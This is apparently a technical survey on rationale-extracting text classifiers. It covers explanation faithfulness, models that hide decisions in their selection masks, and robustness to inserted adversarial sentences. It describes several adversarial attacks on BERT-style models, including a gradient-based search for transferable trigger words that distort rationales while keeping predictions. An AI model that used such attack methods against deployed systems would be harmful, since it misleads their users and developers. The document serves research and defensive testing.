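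Hide&Seek tries to remove the code by filling in the blanks. Suppose a shop sells ice cream only on days of at least 25°C. A selector could hide the temperature on warm days only, and the predictor would learn that a blank means sales. Ellinson and colleagues replace the blanks with random values from the data, so the predictor can't easily tell which values are real. Strictly, this prevents leakage only if the random values are consistent with the kept ones. For simplicity, they draw each value separately, which can produce odd combinations that a predictor might learn to recognise, though they found no sign of this. Their masks are also fractional, mixing some of each feature's true value with the random one. Hide&Seek therefore doesn't strictly guarantee that unselected features are excluded.

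### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order instead. In *predict-select-verify*, a model first answers from the full text. A selector then looks for a few words that lead the same model to the same answer, and a final run verifies that they do. The selection comes too late to influence the answer, so it can't pass on a hidden decision, and accuracy doesn't drop. Jacovi and Goldberg trained BERT on both full and randomly masked texts so that it could handle either.

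This gives up the exclusion guarantee, because the prediction again depends on the full text. The highlight shows what would have been enough for the answer, but as with a heatmap, the model may have relied on something else. It also doesn't protect against misleading text, since the predictor receives all of the text. With only two labels, even a lone full stop will sometimes pass as sufficient, because the model has to give some answer.

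Jacovi and Goldberg make the highlights more informative by comparing the model's answer with an alternative. In one example, BERT labelled a business article about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, it would have chosen business. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to change its answer. A developer could use this to debug the model, even though the highlight doesn't show everything the model used.

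### Explanations that pass the usual tests

Hidden signals can also occur outside text. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues studied graph neural networks in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026). These networks classify graphs, which are sets of connected points (*nodes*) such as the atoms in a molecule. Some first extract a small part of the graph and then classify only that part.

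In the simplest example from Azzolin and colleagues, each graph contains red and blue nodes plus one green and one violet node, and the task is to tell whether there are more blue nodes than red. An extractor could count the red and blue nodes itself, then keep the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier would only need to recognise the colour of the node it received. Accuracy would be perfect, but the explanation would never include a red or blue node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that explanations of this kind can achieve the best possible loss in five existing designs.

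They then checked whether common measures of faithfulness could detect the problem. They trained networks to highlight irrelevant nodes, so that the explanations were certain to be wrong, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. The table shows the percentage of these explanations that each of four measures rejected for one of the networks, with up to 50 changes tried per graph.

| Change to the unselected part | Coloured nodes | Digit images | Molecules | Film-review sentences |
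|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all of it | 12 | 88 | 59 | 8 |
| Delete random connections | 0 | 99 | 72 | 4 |
| Replace it with part of another graph | 0 | 99 | 99 | 14 |
| Delete various parts of it (EST) | 48 | 100 | 96 | 54 |

The older measures fail because each makes only one kind of change. Suppose the extractor keeps the green node because there are five red nodes and three blue ones. Deleting everything else leaves no red or blue nodes, which counts as a tie. The extractor then keeps green again, so the explanation appears faithful. Deleting connections doesn't change the answer, which depends only on the number of nodes.

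The new measure, EST (Extension Sufficiency Test), keeps the explanation and checks whether the network's answer changes when it is combined with many different subsets of the rest of the graph. If EST removes three red nodes and no blue ones, blue becomes the majority and the answer changes, which shows that the green node in the explanation was not the real reason for the answer. EST still missed about half of the bad explanations in the coloured-node task, though trying more subsets per graph raised its rejection rate to about 65%. It can also reject a good explanation if a partial graph is so unnatural that the network behaves unpredictably, and it doesn't detect irrelevant nodes added to an otherwise good explanation.

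Such explanations also appeared in normal training when the settings encouraged short explanations. One network classified digit images with 86.8% accuracy while highlighting the background, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. On film-review sentences, the same design highlighted emotional words, and EST rejected only 4.3%. So whether a design produces meaningful explanations seems to depend on the task, and a developer has to check each trained model.

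### Which checks to run

The checks below start with the cheapest.

1. Read a sample of rationales and compare their lengths across labels. This can reveal lone full stops and empty selections, but not a sensible-looking word that a dominant selector has chosen.
2. Train a small classifier to predict the model's decisions from the masks alone, and compare it with always guessing the most common decision. A better score shows that the masks contain a signal, but not that the predictor uses it. A poor score doesn't rule out a code based on particular words.
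3. Keep the masks and replace the kept words with words from reviews that have the opposite label. If the answers rarely change, the predictor is probably relying on the masks. If they do change, the words matter, but the selector may still have made the decision.
4. Give the rationales to a model that has never trained on this selector's choices, ideally one trained on random masks of similar length. A large drop in accuracy suggests a private code, provided that the model copes well with other short selections. A small drop is good evidence against such a code, but not against a dominant selector.
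5. Keep the rationale, change or delete different parts of the remaining text, and run both the selector and the predictor again. A changed answer shows that unselected text can affect the decision, so this check can expose a dominant selector. Unnatural edits can cause false alarms, and a limited number of attempts can't prove that the rest of the text has no influence.
6. If the application needs proof, use a leak-free method such as SUWR. This guarantees that unselected features affected neither the mask nor the answer, but it can't show that the selected features are good reasons for the label.

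## Testing against inserted text

A selector that sends no hidden signals can still keep misleading words. Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each test text to test how well selectors leave such words out. None of the models were trained on these attacks.

The test used only insertions because a selector can only leave text out, which doesn't help if someone rewrites the sentence that contains the answer. Chen and colleagues also avoided attacks built from a model's gradients, which they thought would probably break every model. Their results therefore apply to an attacker who knows the task but not the model.

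### The inserted sentences

They tried three kinds of insertion:

- a string of random words
- a random sentence from Wikipedia, for instance about the video game character Sonic the Hedgehog
- an *adversarial* sentence, which resembles the text or the question but doesn't change the right answer.

The table shows an adversarial sentence for each of the five datasets, and how much of each text the selector kept. SQuAD is a set of questions that the model answers by copying words from a passage.

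| Dataset | Task | Adversarial sentence | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Check the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married." | "Jason Bourne was unmarried." | 40% of sentences |
| MultiRC | Judge whether Jenny and her friends enjoyed the sun | "Jesse and her foe enjoy the moon when they walked to the sand." | 20% of sentences |
| SQuAD | Find where Super Bowl 50 took place | "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago." | 70% of sentences |
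| Beer | Classify the opinion of a beer's appearance | "The tea looks horrible." | 10% of words |
| Hotel | Classify the opinion of a hotel's cleanliness | "My car is very filthy." | 15% of words |

For FEVER and MultiRC, software built the sentence by swapping words in the claim or question, mostly for their opposites. For the reviews, the sentence always contradicted the label, so a favourable review got a sentence with "horrible" in it and an unfavourable one got a sentence with "fabulous".

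The select-then-predict models were VIB, which draws its masks at random during training, and SPECTRA, which calculates them without randomness. Each used one BERT model as the selector and another as the predictor. The full-text model was a single BERT model.

Chen and colleagues measured the quality of the rationales by their agreement with human highlights, as an F1 score, and by the *attack capture rate*, the share of the inserted text that the selector kept. If the selector picks whole sentences, the capture rate for a single text is either 0% or 100%. If it picks words, keeping only "horrible" from "The tea looks horrible." gives a rate of 20%, counting the full stop as a token, even though the predictor has received the one word that matters.

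### Smaller losses, but not always better answers

Inserting random words or Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only about one or two points, even for full-text models, so there was little loss for a selector to prevent. Adversarial sentences lowered scores far more. The table gives accuracy (F1 for SQuAD) before and after the attack, averaged over insertions at the start and at the end of the text, with the loss in brackets.

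| | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 (12.8) | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 84.0 → 76.5 (7.6) |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 (7.7) | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 63.8 → 63.3 (0.5) |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 (28.1) | 77.1 → 56.5 (20.6) | 65.5 → 45.5 (20.0) |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 (34.3) | 93.8 → 88.0 (5.8) | 95.4 → 89.7 (5.7) |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 (20.2) | 94.0 → 59.3 (34.8) | 94.5 → 51.3 (43.2) |

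The beer result is the best evidence for the robustness argument. Inserting one sentence about tea reduced the full-text model's accuracy to 59.5%, below the 68.9% it would have scored by always giving the most common label. Both select-then-predict models stayed close to 90%, and both had been at least as accurate as the full-text model on the original reviews. The hotel result is just as clear evidence against the argument, because SPECTRA's accuracy fell to 51.3% on a dataset where guessing gives 50%.

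Chen and colleagues conclude that select-then-predict models are generally more robust on four of the five datasets. This is true if robustness means a smaller drop in score under attack, but a drop can also be small because the model's score was low to begin with. On MultiRC, SPECTRA lost half a point from a starting score of 63.8, and all three models ended within a point of each other. On SQuAD, the full-text model lost the most but still scored highest under attack, by 2.6 points over VIB and 13.6 over SPECTRA. SPECTRA was also slightly behind the full-text model on attacked FEVER claims. Judged only by accuracy under attack, VIB was clearly ahead of the full-text model on FEVER and Beer, and SPECTRA only on Beer.

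Whether the trade-off is worthwhile also depends on how often attacks happen. On FEVER, VIB was 2.9 points less accurate than the full-text model on clean passages and 4.7 points more accurate on attacked ones. It would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 38% of passages contained an adversarial sentence. On Beer, VIB matched the full-text model on clean reviews, so there is no such trade-off.

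### Why the hotel selectors failed

One hotel guest wrote that the room was small "but it was clean and very well equipped". When the sentence "My car is very filthy." was added to the start of the review, the model labelled the review negative for cleanliness.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues inserted "My car is" followed by different adjectives and counted how often VIB's selector kept the adjective. It kept "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time, and "old" or "new" 50% of the time. In beer reviews, the selector kept "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

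The hotel selector had apparently learned to pick out words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. This seldom mattered in training, since hotel reviews rarely mention the state of the reviewer's car. "Horrible" is a less specific word, and a selector trained on the appearance of beer may look more for words about colours and foam. The beer selector did worse when the inserted sentence was closer to its task. With "The carpet looks really ugly" (or "beautiful"), VIB's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.1%, though the full-text model did much worse, at 61.6%.

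Selection can even make such a word more harmful. In a 150-word hotel review, a full-text model processes "filthy" along with all the other words, but a selector that keeps 15% passes only about 22 words to the predictor, so "filthy" can have more influence if it is among them. This probably helps explain why VIB and SPECTRA lost more than the full-text model did.

Neither measure of rationale quality shows how serious the failure was. VIB's agreement with human highlights on Hotel fell only from 23.5 to 22.6, while its accuracy fell by almost 35 points. Its attack capture rate was only 18.4%, but a selector that keeps one word of a five-word insertion would score about the same. For short insertions, counting how often the selector keeps the misleading word itself is more informative.

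### The position of the sentence

Averaging the scores for insertions at the start and end of the text hides a large difference on SQuAD. VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the adversarial sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last, although the sentence was equally irrelevant in both places.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a bias from the training data about where answers tend to be. Selectors on FEVER and MultiRC were also less likely to keep the inserted sentence the later it appeared. Full-text models can learn the same kind of bias, and selection doesn't remove it. A developer who tested only insertions at the end could easily conclude that VIB was nearly immune to inserted text on SQuAD.

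### Human highlights attract the attack

On MultiRC, training VIB's selector on text that people had highlighted raised its agreement with human highlights from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the attack capture rate from 35.8% to 58.7%.

*Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. In these datasets, people highlight the part of a passage that deals with the question or claim. The adversarial sentence is a modified copy of that question or claim, so it resembles what people highlight. A selector can match the highlights quite well by keeping whatever looks most like the question or claim, but this rule also selects the adversarial sentence.

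In their own experiments, selectors trained only on human highlights kept between 60.0% and 92.4% of the inserted words, but just 8% to 18% of the other words. Accuracy under attack was higher than a full-text model's in two comparisons and lower in two.

Chen and colleagues report that human highlights made VIB less robust, because its losses grew on all three datasets that had them:

| | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
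|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| VIB with human highlights | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

SQuAD has no human highlights, so the sentence containing the answer served instead. The highlights improved scores on clean text, by more than nine points on SQuAD, but the attack cancelled the improvement and left scores almost the same as without them. A developer would lose little by using highlights, but shouldn't expect them to protect against an inserted sentence that resembles the question.

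### How much the selector's choice matters

For FEVER, Chen and colleagues sorted the attacked examples by whether VIB's selector kept the real evidence and whether it kept the adversarial sentence inserted at the start of the passage.

| What the selector kept | Share of examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and attack | 34% | 83.3 |
| Evidence only | 32% | 91.1 |
| Attack only | 22% | 73.6 |
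| Neither | 12% | 77.7 |

Multiplying each share by its accuracy and adding the results gives the overall accuracy:

.34 × 83.3 + .32 × 91.1 + .22 × 73.6 + .12 × 77.7 = 83.0

The selector kept the adversarial sentence in 56% of examples. When the selector kept both the evidence and the adversarial sentence, the predictor was 7.8 points less accurate than when it was given the evidence without the adversarial sentence. When the selector left out both, the predictor was 13.4 points less accurate. These groups may differ in difficulty, since a passage on which the selector makes mistakes could well be hard for the predictor too. The differences are therefore only a rough guide to how much accuracy would improve with better selection.

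Chen and colleagues then tried to teach the selector to leave out irrelevant text. Their method, *augmented rationale training*, works like this:

1. Take two random sentences from Wikipedia and insert them at random places in a training passage.
2. Penalise the selector for keeping either of them.
3. Train on the correct answers as before.

This requires no knowledge of the attack, and the random sentences look nothing like adversarial ones. It still made the selector much better at excluding adversarial sentences. The share of FEVER examples in which VIB kept only the evidence rose from 32% to 65%, and the share in which it kept the attack text fell from 56% to 9%.

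If accuracy within each group stayed the same, the new shares would give

.060 × 83.3 + .654 × 91.1 + .032 × 73.6 + .254 × 77.7 = 86.7

Chen and colleagues report 87.0, so better selection could account for nearly all of the improvement. The match is approximate evidence because the 87.0 appears to average attacks at the start and end. For VIB with human highlights, the same calculation gives 88.1, two points above the reported 86.1, so better selection explains that result less well.

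| Accuracy under attack | FEVER, before | FEVER, after | MultiRC, before | MultiRC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | 82.6 | 87.0 | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| VIB with human highlights | 81.4 | 86.1 | 63.7 | 65.7 |
| Full text, also trained to predict highlights | 77.1 | 78.7 | 64.0 | 64.8 |

The model in the last row learned to mark the random sentences as irrelevant, but it still read them when it predicted the answer. It improved by 1.6 points on FEVER, while the two models that hid the unselected sentences from the predictor improved by more than four. Learning to identify irrelevant sentences seems to help more when the predictor can't see them.

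The loss from an attack fell most for VIB with human highlights on FEVER, from 8.8 points to 3.9, a reduction of 4.9. Chen and colleagues also give this reduction as 5.9 in their text, but the scores in their table support 4.9. Clean accuracy on FEVER barely changed. With augmented training, VIB would beat the ordinary full-text model on FEVER if about 25% of passages contained an attack, down from 38% without it.

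They tested the method only on FEVER and MultiRC, so it is unclear whether it would have fixed the hotel selector. Random Wikipedia sentences rarely say that something is filthy, so a selector could learn to drop them while keeping every word about cleanliness.

### Training on the attack itself

A developer who knows what the attack looks like can take the simpler approach of adding attacked texts to the training data of an ordinary full-text model. Selection is worth the extra work only if it performs better than this. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches using BERT and RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type.

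Their attack inserted a modified question or claim at a random place in the passage. For example, "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000" became "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998". Software swapped names and numbers for similar ones, and nouns and adjectives for their opposites. Each training text appeared once in its original form and once with an attack inserted. The select-then-predict model followed the 2016 design, with an added penalty whenever the selector kept an inserted word or dropped an original one.

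The table shows scores on attacked test texts (F1 for SQuAD, accuracy for the others).

| | Full text, no attacks in training | Full text, trained on attacks | Selector and predictor, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 62.6 | 61.6 | 66.2 |
| BERT, FEVER | 78.9 | 84.8 | 87.7 |
| BERT, SQuAD | 62.8 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 76.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 83.0 | 92.7 | 93.4 |
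| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 81.0 | 90.4 | 91.4 |

The select-then-predict model scored highest in every row, averaging 10.4 points more than the undefended model. About eight of those points came from training on attacked texts, which can also be done with a full-text model. The selector added the other 2.4. When the full-text model was trained on ten attacked copies of each text instead of one, it still scored lower than the select-then-predict model, and in most cases it did slightly worse than with one copy.

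The selector also added less with the stronger model, an average of 1.3 points for RoBERTa compared with 3.4 for BERT. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are far smaller than current language models, but a modern classifier might not gain as much from a selector as BERT did.

The training worked as intended on MultiRC and FEVER, where the selectors kept at most 6% of the inserted words. On SQuAD, people had rewritten the test attacks to make them more natural, while the training attacks came straight from the software. The selectors kept 28% of the inserted words there with BERT and 16% with RoBERTa, so the training carried over to the more natural attacks, though not completely.

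These selectors kept 96% to nearly 100% of the original words. They filtered out the attack, but a rationale that contains almost the entire passage explains very little. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained selectors on human highlights and attacked texts together. These selectors' rationales contained only 14% to 24% of the original words. On FEVER, accuracy under attack was practically unchanged, at 87.5 with BERT and 93.4 with RoBERTa. On MultiRC, BERT improved from 66.2 to 69.4, but RoBERTa fell from 85.1 to 82.5.

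Shorter rationales can omit information the predictor needs, as an example from MultiRC shows. In the story, five friends bring Susan presents, and she sends each of them a thank-you card. The question is whether she sent five cards, and the attack inserts the ungrammatical text "6 thank-you cards did Helen send". The selector trained on human highlights left out the attack but also the number of friends, so the predictor answered incorrectly. The other selector kept nearly everything except the attack, including the information the predictor needed.

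All of this assumes that the developer can generate the attack in advance. Zhang and colleagues tested one type of attack and say they do not know how the method would handle others. Augmented rationale training used only random Wikipedia sentences, yet it brought VIB to nearly the same accuracy under attack on FEVER (87.0, compared with 87.7 here). The two experiments differed in their training data and where they inserted the attack, but the comparison suggests that a selector may not need to be trained on the exact attack to learn to leave it out.

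### Changing the explanation but not the answer

An attacker might also want to discredit a system by making its explanations look absurd. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) searched for words that change the rationale but not the prediction. In one example, inserting "yet coincidentally first as given" into a beer review did this.

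The search uses the model's gradients, so unlike the earlier tests it requires full access to the model. It looks for a single set of words that works on every text in a dataset:

1. Insert five placeholder words at each of five positions in every text.
2. Calculate how each word's vector would have to change to alter the rationale more and the prediction less.
3. Find the 15 vocabulary words closest to that improved vector, try each one, and keep the best.
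4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, or until the words stop changing.

One version of the attack is meant to stop the selector from keeping the words it kept before, and the other to make it keep only the inserted words. Zhang and colleagues ran both against five select-then-predict designs on five datasets, with BERT and with small recurrent networks. They measured how much the rationales changed only on texts where the prediction stayed the same, and found all five designs vulnerable.

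They also repeated the 2022 test with hand-written sentences on one model, SPECTRA, trained on beer reviews:

| Inserted text | Accuracy | Agreement with human highlights | Share of inserted words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words found by the search | 91.7 → 91.1 | 38.6 → 26.9 | 51% |
| Hand-written sentence | 91.1 → 76.9 | 38.3 → 37.0 | 15% |

The hand-written sentence changed many answers but hardly affected agreement with human highlights. The words found by the search greatly reduced that agreement but hardly affected accuracy. A developer who monitors only accuracy or only agreement could miss one of the attacks.

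In a repeat of the test, the hand-written sentence also lowered SPECTRA's accuracy by about 14 points, compared with 5.7 when Chen and colleagues ran it. The repeat used its own training settings, which may account for the difference. Even so, the repeat's result makes the strongest evidence in favour of selection seem less reliable. The full-text model's 34-point loss was still much larger, but the repeat did not include a full-text model.

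The predictor could stay accurate with such poor rationales because it still received most of the useful words, though with much more irrelevant text. After the search-based attack, SPECTRA kept 83% of the words it had originally selected from within the human highlights, but only 58% of all the words it had originally selected. The rationale was still faithful but less plausible, so a reader would have good reason to doubt the answer.

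Some of the damaged rationales resembled failures that also occur without an attack. Among the affected beer reviews, 57% of the 2016 model's rationales shifted towards punctuation and other meaningless tokens. With a newer design that trains the selector and predictor at different speeds, 48% shifted to remarks that were not about appearance.

Using BERT, training on human highlights and training meant to stabilise the predictions all failed to prevent this. For the last of these, Zhang and colleagues used altered training texts from Li, Hu and colleagues' *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, in which details such as names, places and numbers had been changed outside the human highlights. Li and colleagues had combined these texts with small changes to the token vectors, and reduced the success rate of strong attacks from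 96% to 27%. Their classifier read the whole text and marked a rationale alongside its answer, so the improvement did not come from hiding text from the predictor. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 2016 model on the altered texts, its rationales were still about as easy to disrupt, and on film reviews the version with a recurrent network became more vulnerable.

The inserted words also worked on models other than the one used in the search, though somewhat less well. An attacker could therefore run the search on a copy of a public design and use the words it finds against a system whose internals are secret.

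## Testing on new domains and on cues that stop holding

A selector can learn to leave out inserted sentences and still keep a remark about a beer's smell, because such remarks improved its predictions during training. Good performance on inserted text is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay accurate when a familiar cue no longer predicts the label.

A direct test needs texts in which the cue and the right label disagree. *UNMASK* (2026) describes one for text classifiers. For a cue that goes with the label "positive", the tester collects texts that contain the cue but have a different label, and counts how often the model predicts "positive" anyway. The tester then compares this rate with the rate on texts without the cue. Suppose a classifier reads 200 reviews that praise a beer's smell but dislike its appearance, and calls 30% of them positive. On 200 reviews that dislike the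 appearance and don't praise the smell, it calls 12% positive. With these invented numbers, the test statistic is

z = (.30 − .12) / √(.21 × .79 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 4.4

where .21 is the rate in both groups together. If the cue made no difference, z would exceed 1.64 only 5% of the time, so this classifier almost certainly relies on the smell.

Most of the published evidence comes from a different test, in which a model is trained on one kind of text and tested on another. A new domain changes many things at once. A cue may disappear, reverse or keep working, and genuine reasons may appear in unfamiliar words. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) uses simulations to compare a model that predicts an outcome from a single variable with one that also uses a second variable, X. The model without X did better when X shifted a lot, but the model with X did better when a third variable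 shifted instead. Leaving out a feature can therefore help or hurt in a new domain, depending on what has changed.

### Six kinds of review

In their 2022 study of scoring formulas, Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested select-then-predict models on new domains. They used two groups of three datasets:

- SST (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and Yelp (restaurant reviews), with the labels positive and negative
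- Amazon reviews of digital music, musical instruments and pantry goods, with a third label for neutral reviews.

Chrysostomou and Aletras trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the other two in the same group without further training, which gives 12 pairs of training and test datasets. They compared HardKuma, built from small recurrent networks, with a recurrent network that read the full text. They compared FRESH with a BERT model that read the full text. All scores are macro F1, averaged over five seeds.

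HardKuma did not differ significantly from its full-text counterpart in 9 of the 12 pairs. FRESH did not differ significantly in 5 of the 12, whether it used scaled attention or DeepLift, the two best scoring methods. DeepLift compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a blank input. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that select-then-predict models perform comparably to full-text models in new domains.

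"Comparable" here means about as good, not more robust, which is still useful to anyone who wants the explanations. If selection kept out cues that fail elsewhere, select-then-predict models should catch up with full-text models in new domains, or overtake them. The table shows how many points behind they were on average, calculated from the published scores.

| | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
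| HardKuma | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| FRESH, scaled attention | 2.9 | 5.4 |

HardKuma's deficit hardly changed. FRESH's deficit grew, though it would be 3.4 without its worst pair. Every significant difference favoured the full-text model. Including non-significant differences, FRESH did worse than the full-text model in 11 of the 12 pairs, and HardKuma did worse in 9.

### Why "not significant" does not mean equal

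A significance test asks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. When runs vary a lot, the data may rule out very little. HardKuma's five runs from SST to IMDB averaged 65.7 with a standard deviation of 15.1, while the full-text model averaged 71.9 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference is

√(15.1²/5 + 0.9²/5) = 6.8

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 25 points worse than the full-text model to 13 points better. This counts as one of the nine pairs without a significant difference. On the same pair, FRESH was only 2.5 points behind its own full-text rival, but its runs varied so little that the difference was significant.

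HardKuma's nine pairs against FRESH's five are therefore not evidence that HardKuma is more robust. FRESH with scaled attention scored higher than HardKuma in 11 of the 12 pairs, though it also had the advantage of using BERT.

To show that two models are equally good, a researcher would choose the largest difference that doesn't matter, such as two points, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. When trained on pantry goods and tested on digital music, HardKuma scored 51.0 and the full-text model scored 50.9, with an interval of about 2.3 points either side of the difference. This comes close to showing equality at a two-point margin, but the interval is slightly too wide.

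The amount of text that HardKuma kept also varied across runs. On IMDB, the models trained on SST kept 39.5% of the words on average, with a standard deviation of 33.5. Some runs probably kept most of each review, and those models should do about as well as a full-text model because their input is nearly the same.

### When the rationale gets shorter

The most striking contrast is between the two directions of transfer for SST and Yelp. When trained on SST and tested on Yelp, FRESH scored 88.1 against the full-text model's 87.9, but in the reverse direction it scored 59.3 against 86.8.

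The way rationale length was set may partly explain the results. Chrysostomou and Aletras based it on the dataset they were testing on, so a predictor could train on long rationales and then receive short ones. The word counts below are estimates based on average text lengths.

| Training and test data | Words kept in training | Words kept in test | Full text | FRESH | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
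| SST to Yelp | 3 | 15 | 87.9 | 88.1 | +0.2 |
| SST to IMDB | 3 | 5 | 84.3 | 81.8 | −2.5 |
| IMDB to Yelp | 5 | 15 | 91.0 | 87.8 | −3.2 |
| IMDB to SST | 5 | 3 | 85.8 | 80.9 | −4.9 |
| Yelp to IMDB | 15 | 5 | 88.6 | 78.0 | −10.6 |
| Yelp to SST | 15 | 3 | 86.8 | 59.3 | −27.5 |

The three largest losses are the three cases in which the rationale got shorter, and the loss grows with the amount of shortening. Six pairs are too few to show that shortening explains the losses, and Yelp differs in other ways, such as having 476,000 training reviews, far more than SST or IMDB. HardKuma also did badly when trained on Yelp and tested on film reviews, and Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that so much data led it to learn more patterns specific to restaurants.

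FRESH was also overconfident on SST after training on Yelp. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 33.5 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 for the full-text model. A developer relying on FRESH's confidence to detect an unfamiliar domain would have had little warning.

When trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, HardKuma scored 47.2 and the full-text recurrent network 41.0. Both failed, since the two labels are equally common in the Yelp test set and random guessing would score about 50. The difference between them was not significant, so HardKuma's higher score doesn't show that selection helps. BERT scored 91.0 on the same pair with the full text, so film reviews do contain enough to learn the task.

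### The choice of scores decides the outcome

When trained on SST and tested on IMDB, FRESH scored 81.8 with scaled attention, 64.0 with DeepLift and 52.6 with plain attention. The first score is nearly as good as using the full text and the last is barely better than guessing, so a researcher's conclusion about selection could depend on which method they tried. No method is always the safest choice. When FRESH was trained on Yelp and tested on SST, scaled attention gave the worst predictor of all, while plain attention scored 69.8.

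Chrysostomou and Aletras looked for a reason by comparing importance scores from different models on the same texts. For example, they scored SST sentences with a model trained on SST and with one trained on IMDB, then measured how well the two rankings of words agreed. Scaled attention and DeepLift agreed least and gave the best FRESH predictors. A method that multiplies each token's vector by its gradient agreed much more and gave some of the worst. Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected high agreement to go with good results in new domains, because it would mean that both models attend to the same words. They concluded instead that low agreement indicates less reliance on spurious correlations from training.

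Low agreement between models does not show that a method avoids spurious cues, because random scores also produce low agreement. When each method picked the top 10% of words in SST sentences, the models trained on SST and IMDB agreed on 32% of them with scaled attention, 60% with the gradient method and 10% with random scores. The gradient method also did badly on text from the training domain, and in an appendix Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that this general weakness limited its performance in new domains.

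In one of Chrysostomou and Aletras's examples, the film-review sentence "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the two models trained on film reviews gave most weight to "funny". The model trained on Yelp reviews gave most weight to "behavior", which the researchers consider more typical of restaurant reviews. The models disagreed because the Yelp model relied on a cue from its training domain, so low agreement can be a sign that a model relies on spurious cues. To test whether a scoring method avoids such cues, a researcher would have to plant a known one and count how often the method selects it.

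### Scores from a less sensitive model

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained FRESH's support model to be less sensitive to small changes in its token vectors and tested FRESH on the same 12 pairs. With scaled attention, FRESH improved on 10 of them, and its score on the Yelp-to-SST pair rose from 59.3 to 82.0. They say they chose rationale lengths as the 2022 study did, so if the rationales shrank as much as before, the shorter length cannot have been the whole problem.

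The best evidence for selection in these experiments comes from training on SST and testing on IMDB. FRESH scored 86.3 with a predictor that received only about five words of each review. The full-text version of the new support model scored 83.4, and the ordinary full-text BERT in the earlier study scored 84.3.

Over all 12 pairs, however, FRESH was still about one point behind the full-text version on average. It was ahead in only four or five pairs (the paper gives two different scores for Yelp to IMDB), and Li and colleagues report no significance tests. With plain attention, the new training lowered the score in 9 of the 12 pairs. On Yelp to SST, for example, the score fell from 69.8 to 58.1. Better training of the support model seems to help only with the right scoring method.

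### Texts from later years

Later texts are a milder test, because the task and source stay the same while topics and vocabulary change. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, trained HardKuma, SPECTRA and FRESH on older texts from six collections of news, fact-checks and reviews, then tested them on texts from the same period and from two later periods.

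HardKuma's score on news topics fell from 85% on the original test set to 77% on the latest articles, and SPECTRA's score on misinformation fell from 50% to about 40%. On some reviews, the scores rose. Where HardKuma and SPECTRA did about as well as a full-text model on texts from the training period, they also did so on later texts. Zhao and colleagues recommend using them on newer data only if they pass this comparison on the older texts. This gives developers a simple first check, but it also suggests that selection itself added no protection.

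### Writing an explanation after the answer

None of these studies measured reliance on a particular cue. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) does measure this, but its models see the whole input. Like the joint model of Wiegreffe and colleagues, they answer and then write a free-text rationale. The experiments therefore test whether learning to explain changes what a model relies on, not whether hiding text does.

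Ross and colleagues trained more than 700 models, using two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. To teach models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they used 1,000 to 100,000 examples with explanations from e-SNLI. For everyday multiple-choice questions, they used 1,000 to 7,598 examples with explanations. On both tasks, they compared a model that learned only the answers with one that also learned to write the explanations.

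To find spurious cues, they looked for words that appeared with a label in the training data more often than chance would explain. For example, "sleeping" goes with "contradiction" and "outdoors" with "entailment". They then built a *hard subset* of the test data, in which these words appear with a different label, so a model that relies on them will get the examples wrong. They also used two outside test sets of sentence pairs. HANS tests whether a model relies on superficial similarities in wording and structure, and CAD contains texts that people edited to change the correct label.

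The table shows accuracy on the hard subset of sentence pairs after training on 1,000 examples. For the last column, Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each example had another example's explanation.

| | Answers only | Change with explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 56.9 | +1.4 | −4.4 |
| BART-large | 73.8 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47.6 | +3.6 | 0.0 |
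| T5-large | 75.5 | −0.4 | −2.6 |

Explanations helped BART and GPT-2 a little, and their content mattered, since mismatched explanations gave no such benefit. But the hard subset has only 333 examples, so a two-point difference is about seven examples. The gain for GPT-2 has a standard error of 2.2 points.

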